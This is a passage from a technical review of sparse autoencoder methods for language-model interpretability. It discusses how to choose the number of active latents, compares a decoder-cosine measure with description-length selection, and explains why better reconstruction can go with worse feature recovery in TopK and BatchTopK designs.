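If an autoencoder learns incorrect features at a low budget, correcting the budget later may not fix them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on the 50-feature data by changing the budget linearly to the correct value of 11 over 25,000 steps, then training for another 5,000. An autoencoder that started at 20 learned the correct features, but one that started at 2 ended with many incorrect latents. Longer training at the correct budget might have repaired more of them, but the result suggests that starting high is safer.

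JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent, was less sensitive to its setting. Its average count stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalty strengths. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso credit Anthropic's training method. The data may also have helped. If nearly all features have strengths well above zero, any threshold in the gap between zero and those strengths keeps the same features. A language model whose feature strengths range continuously from strong to very weak may have no such gap.

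### Estimating the right average

For language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a measure that needs only the dictionary. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions overlap more. The measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|.$$

This average hardly changes if a few pairs are very similar, unlike mutual coherence, which depends only on the closest pair. If two otherwise orthogonal directions have cosines of $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ with a shared feature, their cosine with each other is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. On the 50-feature data, the average was lowest at the true count of 11 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU. It was also lowest near 11 with the 50 features packed into 40 dimensions.

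Weak mixing barely changes the measure. In 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma-2 2B, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of 0.0166. If every direction also had a cosine of 0.1 with one shared feature, the average would rise only to about 0.0185. The measure also relies on the true directions being nearly orthogonal. If many related features have similar directions, the correct dictionary might not have the lowest score.

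Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 1B. As the average count rises from a very low value, the measure drops steeply and then levels off at a point they call the elbow.

| Model and layer | Design | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 5 | BatchTopK | Elbow near 200, then a long, nearly flat stretch that contains the minimum |
| Llama-3.2 1B, layer 7 | BatchTopK | Elbow near 200 and a clear minimum |
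| Gemma-2 2B, layer 12 | BatchTopK | Minimum near 200 |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 12 | JumpReLU | Minimum near 250 to 300 |

They also tested how well classifiers could detect known concepts from a few latents, using Kantamneni and colleagues' benchmark of over 100 tasks. Performance peaked near the elbow. This is the best evidence that the measure captures something useful, because the benchmark uses labelled text and doesn't compare dictionary directions.

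The peak is only approximate, though. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found this benchmark to be the most reliable of those it audited. Rerunning it on the same autoencoder changed the accuracy by only about 0.002, and it clearly distinguished BatchTopK from Matryoshka autoencoders. But when four similar Matryoshka designs were compared using 16 latents per classifier, a different design scored highest for each of three training seeds. The benchmark can therefore show that an average of 10 is much worse than 200, but it may not separate 200 from 250.

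An elbow near 200 also doesn't mean that each activation contains 200 features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained only 25 latents on the 50-feature data, the best average was about 7.6, which is the mean number of the 25 most common features that are active at once. The correct average for a language model presumably depends on dictionary size in the same way. If each activation in Gemma-2 2B contained 200 features, that would be about the most that basis pursuit is guaranteed to recover from a random dictionary of 16,384 directions, and far more than a single encoder pass is guaranteed to recover.

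Even so, many public autoencoders may have too few active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most of those on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring autoencoders, averaged fewer than 100 active latents. Kantamneni and colleagues and the developers of the Matryoshka design had also found that autoencoders with low averages did worse on practical tests.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the measure as better at ruling out averages that are clearly too low than at finding an exact optimum. They recommend combining it with classifier tests where labelled data exist. They studied only a few layers and assumed features are single directions. The measure also requires training a series of autoencoders. They tried adjusting the budget automatically during training instead, which worked well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

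### When one average is both too high and too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also projected training activations onto the dictionary directions in layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B. A correct latent's feature is absent from most inputs, so most projections onto that latent should be near zero. A latent that mixes many features should have more large projections, both positive and negative. The projections were widely spread at averages of 10 and 2,000 active latents and much more concentrated at 200.

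At an average of 750, the main group of projections was even narrower than at 200, but a second group appeared above 10. They suspect that some latents had become cleaner while others had started to mix features, because one threshold can be too low for some latents and too high for others. They give the same explanation for JumpReLU's advantage at high averages. The histograms are only indirect evidence for this explanation.

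### Choosing an average by description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, choose the average in a different way. They ask how many bits it would take to send the active latents to someone who already has the dictionary. With $L_0$ active latents, a dictionary of $n$ directions and $B$ bits for each value, an upper bound is

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 n).$$

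Using fewer active latents shortens the message, but keeping the same error then usually takes a larger dictionary, so each active latent takes more bits to identify. For a GPT-2 autoencoder with 65 active latents out of 25,000 and 7 bits per value, the bound is 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers of the original activation at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

They compare this with an extreme dictionary that has a separate direction for every possible text of 128 tokens, and say it needs 13,993 bits. They appear to have multiplied the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them. The formula gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than 1,405 but much closer.

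Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose an acceptable error.
2. Train autoencoders of different sizes and averages that meet it.
3. Round the coefficients as coarsely as the error allows.
4. Calculate the description length from how often each latent takes each value.
5. Keep the autoencoder with the shortest description.

On handwritten digits, the autoencoder that gave the shortest description had latents that looked like pen strokes. Sparser autoencoders had latents that resembled whole digits, and denser ones had small fragments that were harder to interpret.

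Minimizing description length can also discourage needless combinations of features. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10% of inputs. Adding a third latent for "A and B" always lowers the average number of active latents, because one latent replaces two whenever both features occur. If the features are independent, however, the third latent raises the average number of bits needed to specify which latents are active from 0.938 to 0.954 per input. If they occur together on 8% of inputs, it lowers that number to 0.685.

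Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that this method can't choose the average number of active latents for a dictionary of a given size, because it compares autoencoders with nearly the same error. If the size is fixed, changing the average changes the error. The method also has no protection against the mixing they describe. On their synthetic data, the wrong dictionary had a lower error than the correct one with the same number of active latents, so it could meet a given error target with fewer active latents.

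Description length may also favour much lower averages than their measure does. According to the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4, 32 active latents out of about a million give the same error as 88 out of 131,072. At 7 bits per value, describing the active latents takes at most about 860 bits in the first case and 2,100 in the second, so description length would favour the larger dictionary with fewer active latents. This calculation leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary itself, which are few per input when there are enough inputs.

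### Why a better reconstruction can mean a worse dictionary

Researchers usually plot reconstruction error against the average number of active features and prefer the design with the lower error at the same average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made this plot for the 50-feature data and included an autoencoder with the true directions. At every average below 11, the trained autoencoders had lower error than the one with the true directions, so anyone choosing by the plot would reject the correct autoencoder.

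This affects many of the comparisons between fixed and variable counts. Bussmann and colleagues used budgets of at most 64, and four of the five targets in *SoftSAE* on Gemma-2 2B were below 200. The right average may be lower for their dictionaries, which had 16,384 latents instead of 32,768. But if it is near 200, most of these tests used averages at which mixing features lowers the error. BatchTopK's small advantage would then show that it reconstructs activations slightly better, but not that its dictionary is closer to the true one.

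A larger synthetic test shows a similar conflict between reconstruction and feature recovery. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations, hierarchies and an average of 34 active features per input. They trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents, of which an average of 15 to 45 were active. Matching pursuit autoencoders reconstructed the activations best but recovered the true features poorly. Matryoshka autoencoders recovered the features best, despite poor reconstruction. Their highest F1 score was about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for classifiers trained with the true labels. F1 combines the share of a feature's occurrences that a latent detects with the share of the latent's activations that are correct.

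When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit reconstructed the activations better but recovered the features less accurately. They conclude that matching pursuit uses accidental overlaps between directions to lower the error. Greater overlap should make the features harder to identify, so a better reconstruction is a warning sign here.

In a version of the data with deeper hierarchies, the ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty did badly on both reconstruction and feature recovery, so poor reconstruction is not a sign of a good dictionary either.

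Other tests can replace reconstruction only if they are reliable. On the *SoftSAE* test of removing unwanted concepts, TopK, BatchTopK and SoftSAE scored within 0.011 of one another at a target of 80. Chanin found that, depending on the version of this test, two single runs must differ by about 0.03 to 0.09 before the difference is reliable, so the differences between these three designs are too small to interpret. In some versions, scores also fell as training progressed.

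### A fixed count at the correct average

These experiments change the average budget but not how much the true count varies around its average. They also don't include TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their results to apply to TopK because it closely resembles BatchTopK, but the two rules treat inputs with unusually many features differently.

In the five-feature data, the true count averages 2 but varies between inputs. If the features were independent, 32% of inputs would have three or more. With the correct dictionary, TopK with $k = 2$ would then leave out 0.41 features per input on average, even though its budget matches the true average. Its active count would average 1.59, because inputs with fewer than two features would leave places unused. BatchTopK with a budget of 1.8 leaves out about half as many features, 0.2 per input, and that was enough to make it learn wrong directions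 that visibly mix features.

The second theorem supports this inference. Its condition holds whenever any input has more than $k$ active features, even if the average is exactly $k$. However, the theorem assumes no biases, and a decoder bias can prevent mixing between independent features under BatchTopK. In large batches, BatchTopK acts almost like a fixed threshold, so whether it leaves out feature $j$ depends on feature $j$'s strength and hardly at all on feature $i$.

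TopK keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each input, so one feature can displace another. With $k = 1$ and two independent features, TopK leaves out feature 2 only when feature 1 is present and stronger. Latent 1 is therefore always active when feature 2 is left out. A constant bias can't add the missing part of feature 2 on only those inputs, so TopK may mix features even when they are independent.

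Raising $k$ to the largest true count would avoid these omissions but leave spare places on every input with fewer features. The synthetic results suggest that setting the budget too high is safer than setting it too low, but they don't show how far above the average a fixed count should be.

A direct test would keep the average true count at 30 and vary only the spread. One dataset could have 30 features on every input, another 20 or 40, and a third 10 or 50. Researchers would train TopK and BatchTopK on each dataset with a budget of 30 and compare the learned directions with the true ones. If the inference is right, the TopK dictionary should get worse as the spread grows, while the BatchTopK dictionary should change much less. *SynthSAEBench* doesn't settle this question, because its only design with a fixed budget per input is matching pursuit, which also chooses its latents differently.
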